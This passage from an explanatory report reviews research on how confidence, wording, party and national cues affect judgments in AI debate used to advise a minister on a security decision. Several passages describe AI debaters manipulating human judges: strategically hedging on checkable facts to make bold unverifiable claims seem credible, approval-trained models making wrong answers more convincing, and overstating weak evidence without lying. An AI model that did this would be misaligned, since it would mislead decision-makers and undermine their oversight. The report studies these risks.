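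Sah and colleagues tested whether this correction still happens when such evidence is missing or costs something. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. The advisers were fictional. Each was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs. The experimenters told participants that the adviser had seen full-length pictures, so they had good reason to listen.

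In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these five guesses. They then saw five more photographs without feedback, and on these every adviser was right but stated no confidence. Among the inaccurate advisers, the confident ones received an average credibility rating of 2.23 and the unconfident ones 2.84. Among the accurate advisers, confidence helped slightly, with ratings of 4.00 for the confident ones and 3.67 for the unconfident ones. But Sah and colleagues found no clear difference between confident and unconfident advisers in how far people moved towards their advice. People whose adviser had been wrong still moved about 54% of the way, compared with 84% for those whose adviser had been right.

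The second study, with 377 participants and only five photographs, varied the feedback. The figures measure how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 (they ignored it) to 1 (they adopted it).

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one lottery ticket a time | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, the difference could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, people followed the confident adviser's advice almost completely, and whether he was right made no detectable difference. When feedback cost a lottery ticket towards a $100 prize, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence persuaded people directly and discouraged them from checking the advice. A minister with ten minutes for questions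 could make the same mistake by spending them all on the debater who sounds unsure.

### Two advisers and the missing answers

Suppose that two advisers each answer 60% of a minister's yes-or-no questions correctly. The bold one always claims to be 95% sure, and the careful one always says 60%. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, will be:

bold: 0.6 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.36

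careful: 0.6 × (1 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.60)² = 0.24

Someone who answered "50%" to every question would score 0.25, which is better than the bold adviser's score, even though the bold adviser is right more often than not. A minister who took the bold adviser's probabilities at face value would treat odds of 3 to 2 as odds of 19 to 1. Without knowing the outcomes, the minister cannot tell which adviser is better, and the confidence heuristic would lead him to favour the bold one.

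The minister could quickly discover the bold adviser's overconfidence by checking his answers against outcomes. Suppose the minister starts out thinking it equally likely that the adviser is right 95% of the time, as he claims, or 60% of the time. Each correct answer favours the 95% figure by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1, and each error favours the 60% figure by 0.40/0.05, or 8 to 1. If the adviser gets three of five independent questions right, the odds are about 16 to 1 that he is right only 60% of the time. But if only two questions are ever resolved, an adviser who is right 60% of the time has a 36% chance of getting both right, and the odds would then be about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the 95% figure.

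The minister in the air-defence case may wait a year for a single outcome, and even that may be inconclusive. Friedman (2025) notes that the line between success and failure in national security is often subjective, which makes it harder to say whether a decision-maker was too optimistic. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that plenty of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces people's overconfidence in their own judgment, but that everyday feedback is more often patchy, late and biased.

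An AI debate can partly make up for this, because an opponent can expose errors before anyone knows the outcome. The car-accident experiment suggests that an exposed error on one point also reduces trust in a speaker's other claims, since the witnesses' mistakes were about what they had done earlier, not about the accident. If the opponent shows that a debater got the length of a training course wrong, the minister may also trust that debater's forecast about C less.

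However, a debater trained to win could adapt by hedging on facts that anyone can look up while making bold claims about C's intentions. This might even help it, since *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that listeners take variation in confidence as a further sign of expertise. Advisers could seem more expert even with lower average confidence, provided that they varied it more. A minister who saw the debater admit small uncertainties might wrongly infer that its bold claims about C's intentions were well founded.

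### Probabilities in words and in numbers

One way to discipline a debater is to make it state probabilities as numbers, as Irving and colleagues suggested. Many people in intelligence work object that numbers give a guess more authority than it deserves. In a 2015 memorandum, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts not to express likelihood in percentages.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the objection with 407 national security officials on two advanced military courses. Most were American officers around the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. They read fictional proposals, such as a raid to free hostages from a compound in Syria, and rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported acting and, separately, waiting for more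 information. Some officials read that analysts judged it "likely" that the hostages were there and "very likely" that soldiers could then rescue them. Others saw the same judgments given as 65% and 80%.

Numbers did not make officials more willing to act. Across three kinds of proposal, average support in the main group of 208 fell by 0.10 points, a change indistinguishable from zero. The clearest effect came from a separate group of 199 officials who saw only a version of the hostage case with middling odds. Numbers lowered their support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The evidence that numbers reduced officials' support for action comes mainly from this scenario. Friedman and colleagues concluded that numbers made people more cautious, but they could not say whether people understood the risk better or disliked acting on numbers.

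*More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, an InvestmentNews report on a study of numerical estimates, seems to suggest the opposite. In that study, 187 undergraduates judged people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" to be more confident than people who gave "2,600 miles", and participants in a price-guessing game preferred advice from those who gave more precise figures. But the two kinds of precision work differently, because the extra digits in 2,611 contain no warning, while an official who reads "65%" can see a 35% chance of finding an empty compound, which he could overlook if he read "likely". A debater who writes "C has 11,340 troops near the border" may gain from false precision even if stating a probability would make the minister more careful.

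Officials did do worse with numbers when they had to make their own estimates. Friedman and colleagues asked the main group 35 questions on foreign policy and security, and had some answer in percentages and others choose among seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain". Those who used percentages gave estimates further from 50% (26 points away on average, compared with 19), and their Brier scores were 14% worse. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the loss, and the difference was not significant among the better half. Training may help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that two minutes of training improved the performance of officials prone to overconfidence. This suggests that in an AI debate, numbers are safer in the arguments a minister reads than in the verdict he gives, unless he has had some practice.

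A single probability also leaves out how confident analysts are in their judgment. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) separates this confidence from the probability that the judgment is true. Two debaters might both put the chance of an attack at 40%, one from intercepted orders and the other from a rough count of past crises. The second estimate is probably more likely to change if new satellite images arrive in a month, and a minister who can wait for them would want to know that before deciding.

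### What readers take from a model's wording

Language models add a further difficulty, because their wording may not reflect the uncertainty in their calculations. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or to its answer being true. Participants did not see these probabilities.

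For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the correct one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

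Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording so that explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence followed the phrase closely. When the researchers selected cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model, their answers were right 33% of the time and the model's were right 39% of the time. A judge in their position needs someone to offer the better answer, which a debate might do.

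The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long since superseded, and many of the questions were hard for them. A newer experiment, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), gives some support. People advised by an AI were surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high (effect size 0.12) and, to a smaller extent, when its advice was correct (0.03). Both effects were small, moving average confidence by less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

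### Fluency, length and content

Readers may also respond to an argument's processing fluency, which is how easily they can take it in. Clear print, simple grammar and repetition all increase fluency, and psychologists have found that easily processed statements tend to feel truer. A plausible explanation is that people mistake ease for familiarity, and familiar claims are more often true than unfamiliar ones.

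People easily confuse fluency with length and content. "C's autumn exercises have never ended in an attack" means the same as "It has not hitherto been the case that exercises conducted by C in the autumn have culminated in an attack", but it is shorter and more fluent. Adding that C has recalled its field hospitals would also lengthen the argument, but it would give the minister a new reason to expect no attack, which ought to move him if it is true.

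Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when the explanations were long, but were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The long explanations also contained more reasoning, so the study did not test the effect of padding alone.

The rewritten arguments in Liu and colleagues' detective debates combined even more of these features. Padding adds length without content, and jargon usually makes a text less fluent, so ease of reading is unlikely to explain the whole shift in verdicts. A clean test of fluency would keep the claims and word count fixed and change only how easily the text reads. Such a test might matter less for a debate between two copies of the same model, which are likely to write equally smoothly, than for a comparison between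 a model's argument and an official's memo.

### Training for approval, and what came after

In 2024, Wen and colleagues showed that training language models on human approval could make their wrong answers more convincing, so that people checking the answers accepted more errors. The models they tested are now several generations old. In a similar later study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to be persuasive, which made them slightly less accurate. Other recent work has examined models' statements of confidence and whether people should rely on them.

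*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that commercially available models, like people, were on average too sure of being right. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. If this pattern extends to forecasts about a rival state, which are hard, a model's confidence will be least reliable on the questions where a minister most needs help.

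*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looked inside models for the source of their overconfidence. When a model had answered a question wrongly, such as by calling the politician Henry Feilden an architect, the researchers replaced its answer with either the correct one or another plausible but wrong one, such as "priest", and examined how its stated confidence changed. The two substitutions had similar effects. The model's confidence depended on the answer it had committed to and was largely insensitive to whether that answer was true. Debaters with assigned sides are also committed to an answer from the start. Although the experiment did not involve debates, it gives reason to doubt that debaters' stated confidence would warn a judge when they were defending the wrong answer.

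*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that models can report useful confidence alongside an answer without special training. But equivalent ways of asking changed the scores enough to alter decisions that depended on a threshold, and a model asked repeatedly could repeat the same error with high confidence. The paper recommends using low confidence to decide what to verify, and warns that displaying confidence can falsely reassure people. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that the confidence models stated in words was less well calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, which is consistent with Steyvers and colleagues' results. But those models answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, so the finding is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

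Wording may sway an AI judge differently from a human one. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models' confidence in their own reasoning depended more on its phrasing than on its accuracy. In one model, second thoughts such as "wait perhaps" went with higher confidence, whereas people are less confident in a statement that comes with "I am not sure". The experiment did not test whether models respond to a debater's text in the same way, but if they do, a style that impresses an AI judge might put off a human one.

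### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether looking things up protects people from a confident AI's mistakes. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated which answer was right, saw the answer and argument of a 2023 version of GPT-4, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right 75% of the time.

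After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even on the 12 questions where it was wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions than on the others, so the research helped them somewhat to tell wrong answers from right ones. But an ideal user of Bayes' rule would have done better. Evidence about a false claim can sometimes mislead such a person, but averaged over many false claims it should lower their log odds, the measure of confidence that Recchia and colleagues used. Twelve questions is a small sample, and some may have been unusually misleading, but participants' own accounts suggest a simpler mistake. Several took finding no contradiction as confirmation, when they may just not have known where to look.

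Half the participants also received a list of suggested questions to research, written by the same model to help them check its answer. The list did not help. Participants who received it got 73% of the test questions right, compared with 74% in the other group, so neither group did better than someone who accepted the model's answer every time. Experts reviewed the lists for the test questions the model had got wrong and judged that, on average, only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Officials who ask an AI system how to check its advice could have the same problem, particularly outside their specialism.

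In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried a simple form of debate in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an older model, and half of them also saw a single argument for each possible answer. Those who did not see the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, at 75%. Those who saw them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. The debate had only one round, so neither debater could answer the other's argument.

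## How do party and national loyalties affect judgments on security questions?

The minister in the air-defence case is judging the intentions of a rival state, and his party may have taken a side on the shipment. His loyalties may therefore make him prefer one answer, whereas few people mind which answer to a question about Lojban is right. Researchers have two main explanations of how such loyalties affect judgment, and they differ on whether a good debate can be expected to overcome that effect.

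### Protecting the group, or starting from different beliefs

The first explanation is identity protection. One citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on gun policy, but it can lead friends who feel strongly about guns to stop trusting that citizen. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people therefore tend to read evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group, and that skilled reasoners do this best.

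Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They measured the numeracy (skill with numbers) of 1,111 American adults and then showed them the results of an invented study. Some participants saw a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The figures are evidence against the cream, because 75% of those who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who did not. At a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers as results for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns for whether crime fell or rose. The experimenters swapped the column headings for half the participants, so that only one version of the figures supported the ban.

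More numerate people did better on the skin cream question. On the handgun ban question, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their side than when it did not. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points.

The result became famous, but Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find good evidence for its main claim when they repeated the experiment on a large scale in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Participants favoured answers that suited their politics, but numeracy did not reliably strengthen this tendency.

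In the second explanation, partisans differ mainly in what they already believe and whom they trust. A numerate person might think, from years of reading, that handgun bans reduce crime. If the table seems at first glance to show that bans increase crime, she finds this odd and works out the percentages, but if it seems to confirm her view, she does not check. She would then show Kahan's pattern without any wish to please her friends. A less numerate person who was equally sceptical could not show it, because he would not know how to check.

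*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2021) reports three studies that measured participants' factual beliefs beforehand and controlled for them. Political identity still affected how people rated evidence, but the studies found no evidence that this effect was larger among more sophisticated reasoners. Sophistication instead tended to magnify the effect of prior beliefs. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian or Biased?* (2020), the same researchers gave people noisy evidence on partisan questions, and the more analytical participants ended up closer to what Bayes' rule required.

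People probably do judge evidence in ways that protect their party or national identity, but the evidence that intelligent people do this most is weak. Intelligence does not make ministers worse judges, though it may make them better at finding the flaw in whichever debater's case surprises them.

### A design that could separate the explanations

Controlling for prior beliefs statistically is imperfect, because any part of someone's beliefs that a questionnaire misses will look like an effect of party. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2024) uses a better design that makes prior beliefs irrelevant.

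He asked people questions with numerical answers on politically charged subjects. Each participant gave a figure such that the true answer seemed equally likely to lie above it or below it. The participant then received a message that the answer was higher, or lower, than that figure. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always told the opposite, and the participant had to judge which. Suppose the two sources are equally likely and the message is "higher". Then

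P(truthful source | "higher") = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The participant thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below the figure. The truthful source would send "higher" if it is above, and the false source would send "higher" if it is below, so the message gives no information about whether its source is truthful, whatever the participant believed at the start. Thaler's participants showed motivated reasoning by trusting the message more when it favored their party.

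A defence ministry could use the method to test its own officials on questions such as how many days C's fuel would last. It could not test them on C's intentions, because the experimenter has to know the answer before sending a true or false message.

### When a party's endorsement counts

Researchers on foreign policy have mostly studied cues, meaning information about who supports a position, as distinct from the reasons for it. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine experiments at once on about 2,000 respondents to a 2012 American survey. The questions included whether to bomb Iran's nuclear programme, intervene in Syria and shift the military's focus towards China. Everyone read a short description of the issue. A control group then gave an opinion, while the other participants first read a view attributed to experts with no stated party, to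 Republican experts or to Democratic experts. The text was otherwise identical.

The effect of each attribution depended on how opinion was divided in the control group. Where many people did not share the experts' view but the parties differed little, all three versions moved opinion, including the one that named experts from the opposing party. Where the parties were already far apart, people resisted experts without a party and responded only to experts from their own party, which widened the gap.

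Guisinger and Saunders think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that party cues affected support for an imaginary intervention in South Korea, while casualty figures had no significant effect. But he ran his experiment in June 2006, when the Iraq War was going badly, and Democrats and Republicans differed widely over the intervention regardless of what they had read. Information might have mattered more in a similar experiment on an issue the parties had not yet argued over.

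If this pattern applies to the shipment, a debate would do the most good before the parties take positions on it. Six months into a public row, the minister might accept only from a colleague a point about training times that he might earlier have accepted from anybody.

In two experiments on attitudes to military alliances, Alley (2023) divided each American party into four wings by how isolationist and how militant people were. Cues from politicians of a person's own party changed attitudes in at least three of the four wings, though some people's views were rigid. When politicians of the same party disagree, their careers seem to matter to the public. Jost (2023), in *Armies and Influence*, reports that Americans deferred to more experienced figures, especially those with a background in a trusted institution, even if that institution's main work had little to do with the issue. People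 may therefore defer to a retired general on questions where a general has no special knowledge.

None of this shows that a party cue makes people deaf to arguments. The two possibilities are easier to distinguish in a formula:

support = a + b × argument + c × cue + d × (argument × cue)

Here "argument" equals 1 if the person reads a case for the policy and 0 otherwise, and "cue" equals 1 if the person learns that their party's leader opposes the policy. The argument's effect is b without the cue and b + d with it. If loyalty makes people less receptive to arguments, d should be negative and cancel much of b.

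Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) estimated these effects in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*. They gave 4,531 American partisans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, sometimes adding that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position affected people's attitudes, often more than the arguments did, but the study found no evidence that it made the arguments meaningfully less effective. People seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of information and add them up.

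Suppose a good argument raises a minister's support for the shipment by 5 points and his leader's opposition lowers it by 8. The argument had its full effect, since without it his support would have fallen by 8 points instead of 3, but an observer who sees the drop may conclude that he ignored it. Recording his stated probability or level of support before and after the debate would show at least the net change, which a yes-or-no verdict would hide.

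This is the most encouraging finding here for AI debate, and it counts against the strongest versions of identity protection. But the participants answered a private survey, so nobody in their party would learn what they said. *Elites in the Making and Breaking of Foreign Policy* (Saunders 2022), a research review, lists career and electoral incentives tied to party among the things that distinguish foreign-policy elites from the public. A minister whose verdict could end his career might understand an argument and still rule against it.

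### Peers and general outlook

The public does not simply follow politicians, and can split along party lines even when the leaders of both parties agree. In July 2014, when Israel responded to rocket fire from Gaza with airstrikes and a ground incursion, leading Democrats and Republicans all backed Israel, and the Senate unanimously passed a resolution blaming Hamas. Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017) point out in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* that ordinary Democrats did not follow their leaders. In one poll, 60% of Republicans blamed Hamas for the violence, while 29% of Democrats blamed Hamas and 26% blamed Israel.

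Kertzer and Zeitzoff ran five experiments with about 4,500 American adults between 2014 and 2016. According to the Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, participants read an invented newspaper article, presented as real, about a foreign-policy dispute such as whether to send more American forces to Asia in response to China's rise. The politicians or parties supporting the policy varied between versions of the article. Some versions also said that other people taking the survey broadly supported the policy, some said that they broadly opposed it, and some didn't mention them.

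Participants were consistently more supportive of a policy when they heard that most other respondents supported it, and less supportive when they heard that most opposed it. The effects of politicians' views varied greatly from issue to issue, and were weaker among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Overall, Kertzer and Zeitzoff found that peers' views influenced participants at least as much as politicians' views did. The experiments do not show why peers had this influence. People may have wanted to conform, or may have reasoned that a widely shared view is more likely to be sound.

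Participants also reported how far they believed in using force and how large a part they thought the United States should play in the world. These attitudes predicted support for a policy much better than anything in the article did, including both kinds of cue. This is unsurprising, since people who dislike military force can be expected to oppose a military build-up. But it means that whether a minister is a hawk or a dove may be a better guide to his starting point than his party label.

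### How hawks and doves read the same signal

People's outlook also affects what they learn from a rival's behaviour. Governments try to reassure one another with costly signals, which are actions that a state with hostile plans would be reluctant to take, such as giving up equipment it would need for a weapon. In theory, that reluctance makes the signal believable to everyone.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two experiments on Americans' reactions to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Doves, who had needed the least reassurance to begin with, tended to become more trusting, while hawks largely did not, so the two groups moved further apart. The researchers interpret this as motivated scepticism, a readiness to dismiss information that conflicts with one's general view of the world.

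A pattern like this can also arise without any motive. Suppose C withdraws a brigade from the border. The calm minister, who puts the chance of an attack at 30%, thinks C would do this 80% of the time if it had no plans to attack and 20% of the time if it did. For him the withdrawal favours peace by 4 to 1. The worried minister, who puts the chance at 70%, also thinks a peaceful C would withdraw 80% of the time, but he believes a C planning to attack would stage a false withdrawal 60% of the time. For him the withdrawal favours peace by only 1.33 to 1.

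If both ministers give the evidence its full weight in the odds formula, the calm minister's estimate falls from 30% to about 10%, and the worried minister's from 70% to about 64%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 54, although neither has reasoned badly given his other beliefs. Their disagreement is now about how often C stages false withdrawals.

A debater can address that question using C's record. If C has pulled troops back before each of its last three attacks, the worried minister has a point that the calm one should consider. The worried minister's scepticism is harder to defend if C has never done so. He may have reached it honestly or adopted it to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, and his reaction to the record would help show which. Debaters who argue only about whether the brigade left would miss the source of the disagreement.

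### An AI from a rival state

The loyalties discussed so far concern people and governments, but AI debaters may also seem to have a nationality. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (July 2026) analysed an experiment in which 403 American adults argued with a chatbot. Some argued with "DiscoveryAI", presented as an American company's product, and others with "ZhengheAI", presented as a Chinese company's. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o.

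The topic was either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against the participant's starting view, over three rounds. On a scale where 100 meant full agreement with the chatbot's side, participants moved from 25.4 to 35.8 on average. (The experiment had no group that talked about something else, so some of this shift might have happened anyway. That does not affect the comparison between the labels.)

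Before the conversation, people who expected a Chinese system rated it about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on honesty and good intentions (termed "human-like trust") than people given the other label. They rated its competence no lower, and the label had no detectable effect on how far they changed their minds. The study was large enough to rule out an effect on attitude change of more than about 0.28 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. Participants also showed little sign of resistance during the conversations. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the AI or its origin, in similar proportions under both labels.

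People high in collective narcissism, an inflated and defensive pride in one's nation, were harder to persuade in general. They resisted the supposedly American system as much as the Chinese one.

The result is harder to apply to the minister than it looks. China had no obvious stake in whether an American thinks surveillance necessary, so participants may have been reasonable to ignore the label. But if a system built in C argued that A should keep its air defences at home, the minister would have good reason to ask who had trained it. The participants also had no second debater to remind them of the system's origin, whereas an opponent that gains from raising it could do so in every round.

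### AI judges and foreign endorsers

An AI judge has no party or country to defend, but it can still respond to cues about who supports a policy. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on two dull international policies, a shared system for customs paperwork and another for reporting cyberattacks. The models scored each policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). Each description ended with a sentence naming the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter. In half the runs the model gave only a number, and in the other half it added a short reason.

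| Model | Asked for | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Score only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| | Score and reason | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| | Score and reason | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| | Score and reason | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
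| DeepSeek Chat | Score only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| | Score and reason | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

GPT-5 scored the same policies 17 points lower when Russia supported them than when the United States did. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model of the four, gave similar scores whoever the supporter was, but when it had to explain its judgments, its score for Russian-backed policies fell by 33 points. Gemini became more lenient towards China and Russia when it gave reasons. Asking an AI judge to explain its verdict, as a cautious government would, may therefore change the verdict.

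The experiment was small, with only two policies and ten answers from each model for every combination of policy and supporter. More answers to the same text would show how much a model varies between runs, but not whether the pattern holds for other policies. The descriptions were also only a few lines long, so the final sentence stood out more than it would in a 900-word debate transcript.

Chupilkin accepts in part one reply to the charge of bias, that a supporter's identity can be relevant evidence. Russian backing for a system through which governments report their cyber weaknesses raises the question of who will read the reports. If a model were weighing that risk, the supporter should affect its score much more for the cyber policy than for the customs policy. Claude Sonnet's scores fit this pattern for Russia. Compared with American support, Russian support lowered its score for the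 customs policy by 1 point and for the cyber policy by about 29. Russian support lowered Gemini's score for each policy by about 49 points, which looks more like a general discount on anything Russian. Chupilkin objects mainly that models consider the supporter without being asked and without stating how much it counts.

Models also differ in what they recommend when no supporter is named. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, all now old, on 400 expert-written scenarios. Some, including Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama models, chose force significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia.

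A successor study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight newer models on nuclear questions. In crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged across models, it was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. The difference between countries need not be bias, because nuclear powers have different doctrines and a model may be right to take them into account. The models were also inconsistent, which is harder to defend. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

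A government that chooses an AI judge is therefore also choosing how inclined that judge is to recommend escalation, perhaps without knowing it. Two models could judge the same air-defence debate differently because one was more inclined to recommend force before the debate began. These benchmarks have no correct answers, so they can show that the models' inclinations differ but not which model's is right.

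### The cues in an air-defence debate

A transcript about the shipment could contain many of the cues that these experiments varied. Most of those cues also carry some information, so the minister can't ignore them all.

| Cue | Example in the debate | What it could properly tell the minister | What experiments on similar cues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | "Your party's defence committee backs the shipment" | Whether parliament is likely to pay for it | Guisinger and Saunders: own-party cues matter most once the parties are divided |
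| Peers | "Most officials surveyed are in favour" | Whether people with separate knowledge agree | Kertzer and Zeitzoff: consistent effects on the public |
| Credentials | "A retired general calls the batteries essential" | Whether the claim comes from someone who would know | Jost: deference that can extend beyond a person's field |
| Ally or rival | "C's foreign ministry wants A to refuse" | What C fears, or wants A to think it fears | Chupilkin: large effects on some AI judges |
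| Origin of the AI | "The other system was built in C" | Whether its builder could have shaped its arguments | Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst: less initial trust, no detectable effect on persuasion |

C's objection is probably the easiest of these to misread. C might object because the batteries would frustrate an attack, or because it sees them as a threat and would attack in response, so its objection doesn't necessarily mean the shipment is a good idea. Suppose that C would protest 90% of the time if the shipment would deter it and 80% of the time if the shipment would provoke it. The protest then favours deterrence by only 1.125 to 1, which would raise a minister's confidence that the shipment would deter C from 50% to about 53%. A debater could make the protest seem like much stronger evidence without saying anything false.

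Party cues give a debater similar freedom. Every attribution that Guisinger and Saunders used was true, though vague, because they could find members of both parties on the relevant side of each issue. If the minister's party is divided over the shipment, one system can truthfully report that many of his colleagues support it, and the other that many oppose it. Once the party has settled on a position, only one debater can cite it, which gives that debater an advantage unrelated to C. Hiding party labels from the minister would not remove this advantage if he already knows his party's position, as he probably does.

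## Do officials weigh evidence more evenly than the public?

Most participants in the experiments on party and national cues were ordinary citizens, who lose nothing by misreading evidence. Ministers work with evidence for a living and are accountable for how they use it, which might make them more careful. But they probably also went into politics because they had strong opinions, and they have had years of practice defending them. To find out which influence is stronger, researchers have given politicians and civil servants the same kinds of task as the public.

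### A table with one correct reading

In 2014, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take an online survey, and 954 did. Two years later, 1,006 ordinary Danes answered the same questions. Participants first said how far they preferred public to private providers of local services, a perennial dispute in Danish politics. Later, some of them saw these invented figures:

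| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

Participants had to say which school performed best based on this information, and could not answer "don't know". The correct answer is the private school, because 84% of its parents were satisfied, compared with 77% at the public school, and the instructions said that the two schools had very similar pupils and parents. As in the skin cream table, the largest number is misleading. Other participants saw the rows swapped, so that the public school did better, or saw the same numbers for "School A" and "School B". A parallel experiment used road maintenance.

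With neutral names, 73% to 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their views on public services made no detectable difference. Once the labels said "public" and "private", those views mattered a great deal. Baekgaard and colleagues' regression results imply these rates of correct answers for councillors at the two ends of the attitude scale:

| Provider that did better | Strongest supporters of private provision | Strongest supporters of public provision |
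|---|---|---|
| Private school | 98% | 56% |
| Public school | 42% | 92% |
| Private road contractor | 89% | 38% |
| Public road service | 61% | 84% |

The effect of attitudes was statistically significant in every row but the last. About a quarter of the councillors had the highest possible score in favour of public provision, so the table doesn't describe only a few extremists. When the private school did better, 44% of its strongest opponents picked the public one, according to *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, an announcement from the researchers' faculty, Aarhus BSS.

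Two of the figures are below 50%, worse than guessing, because the larger raw number and the councillor's own preference both pointed to the wrong provider. The labels also made councillors more accurate than the neutral group when the correct answer matched their preference. A ministry that tracked only its officials' average accuracy could miss a bias like this, because higher accuracy on welcome results would offset lower accuracy on unwelcome ones.

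Citizens showed a similar pattern for schools but no clear bias for roads. The difference between citizens and councillors was not significant. The councillors' experience of handling evidence did not detectably reduce their bias.

Some councillors may have relied on what they already knew about public and private schools, which is not necessarily motivated reasoning. Baekgaard and colleagues consider this less likely, because they told respondents to judge by the figures alone. Others may have used the survey to express an opinion, since their answers had no consequences for them. A councillor choosing a real contractor might take more care over the percentages, but would also have more at stake politically.

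### Adding more evidence

Baekgaard and colleagues expected that more evidence would be harder to misread. Their next experiment compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, with results for one, three or five types of treatment. For each type, the better provider succeeded with about 83% of its patients and the worse one with about 75%.

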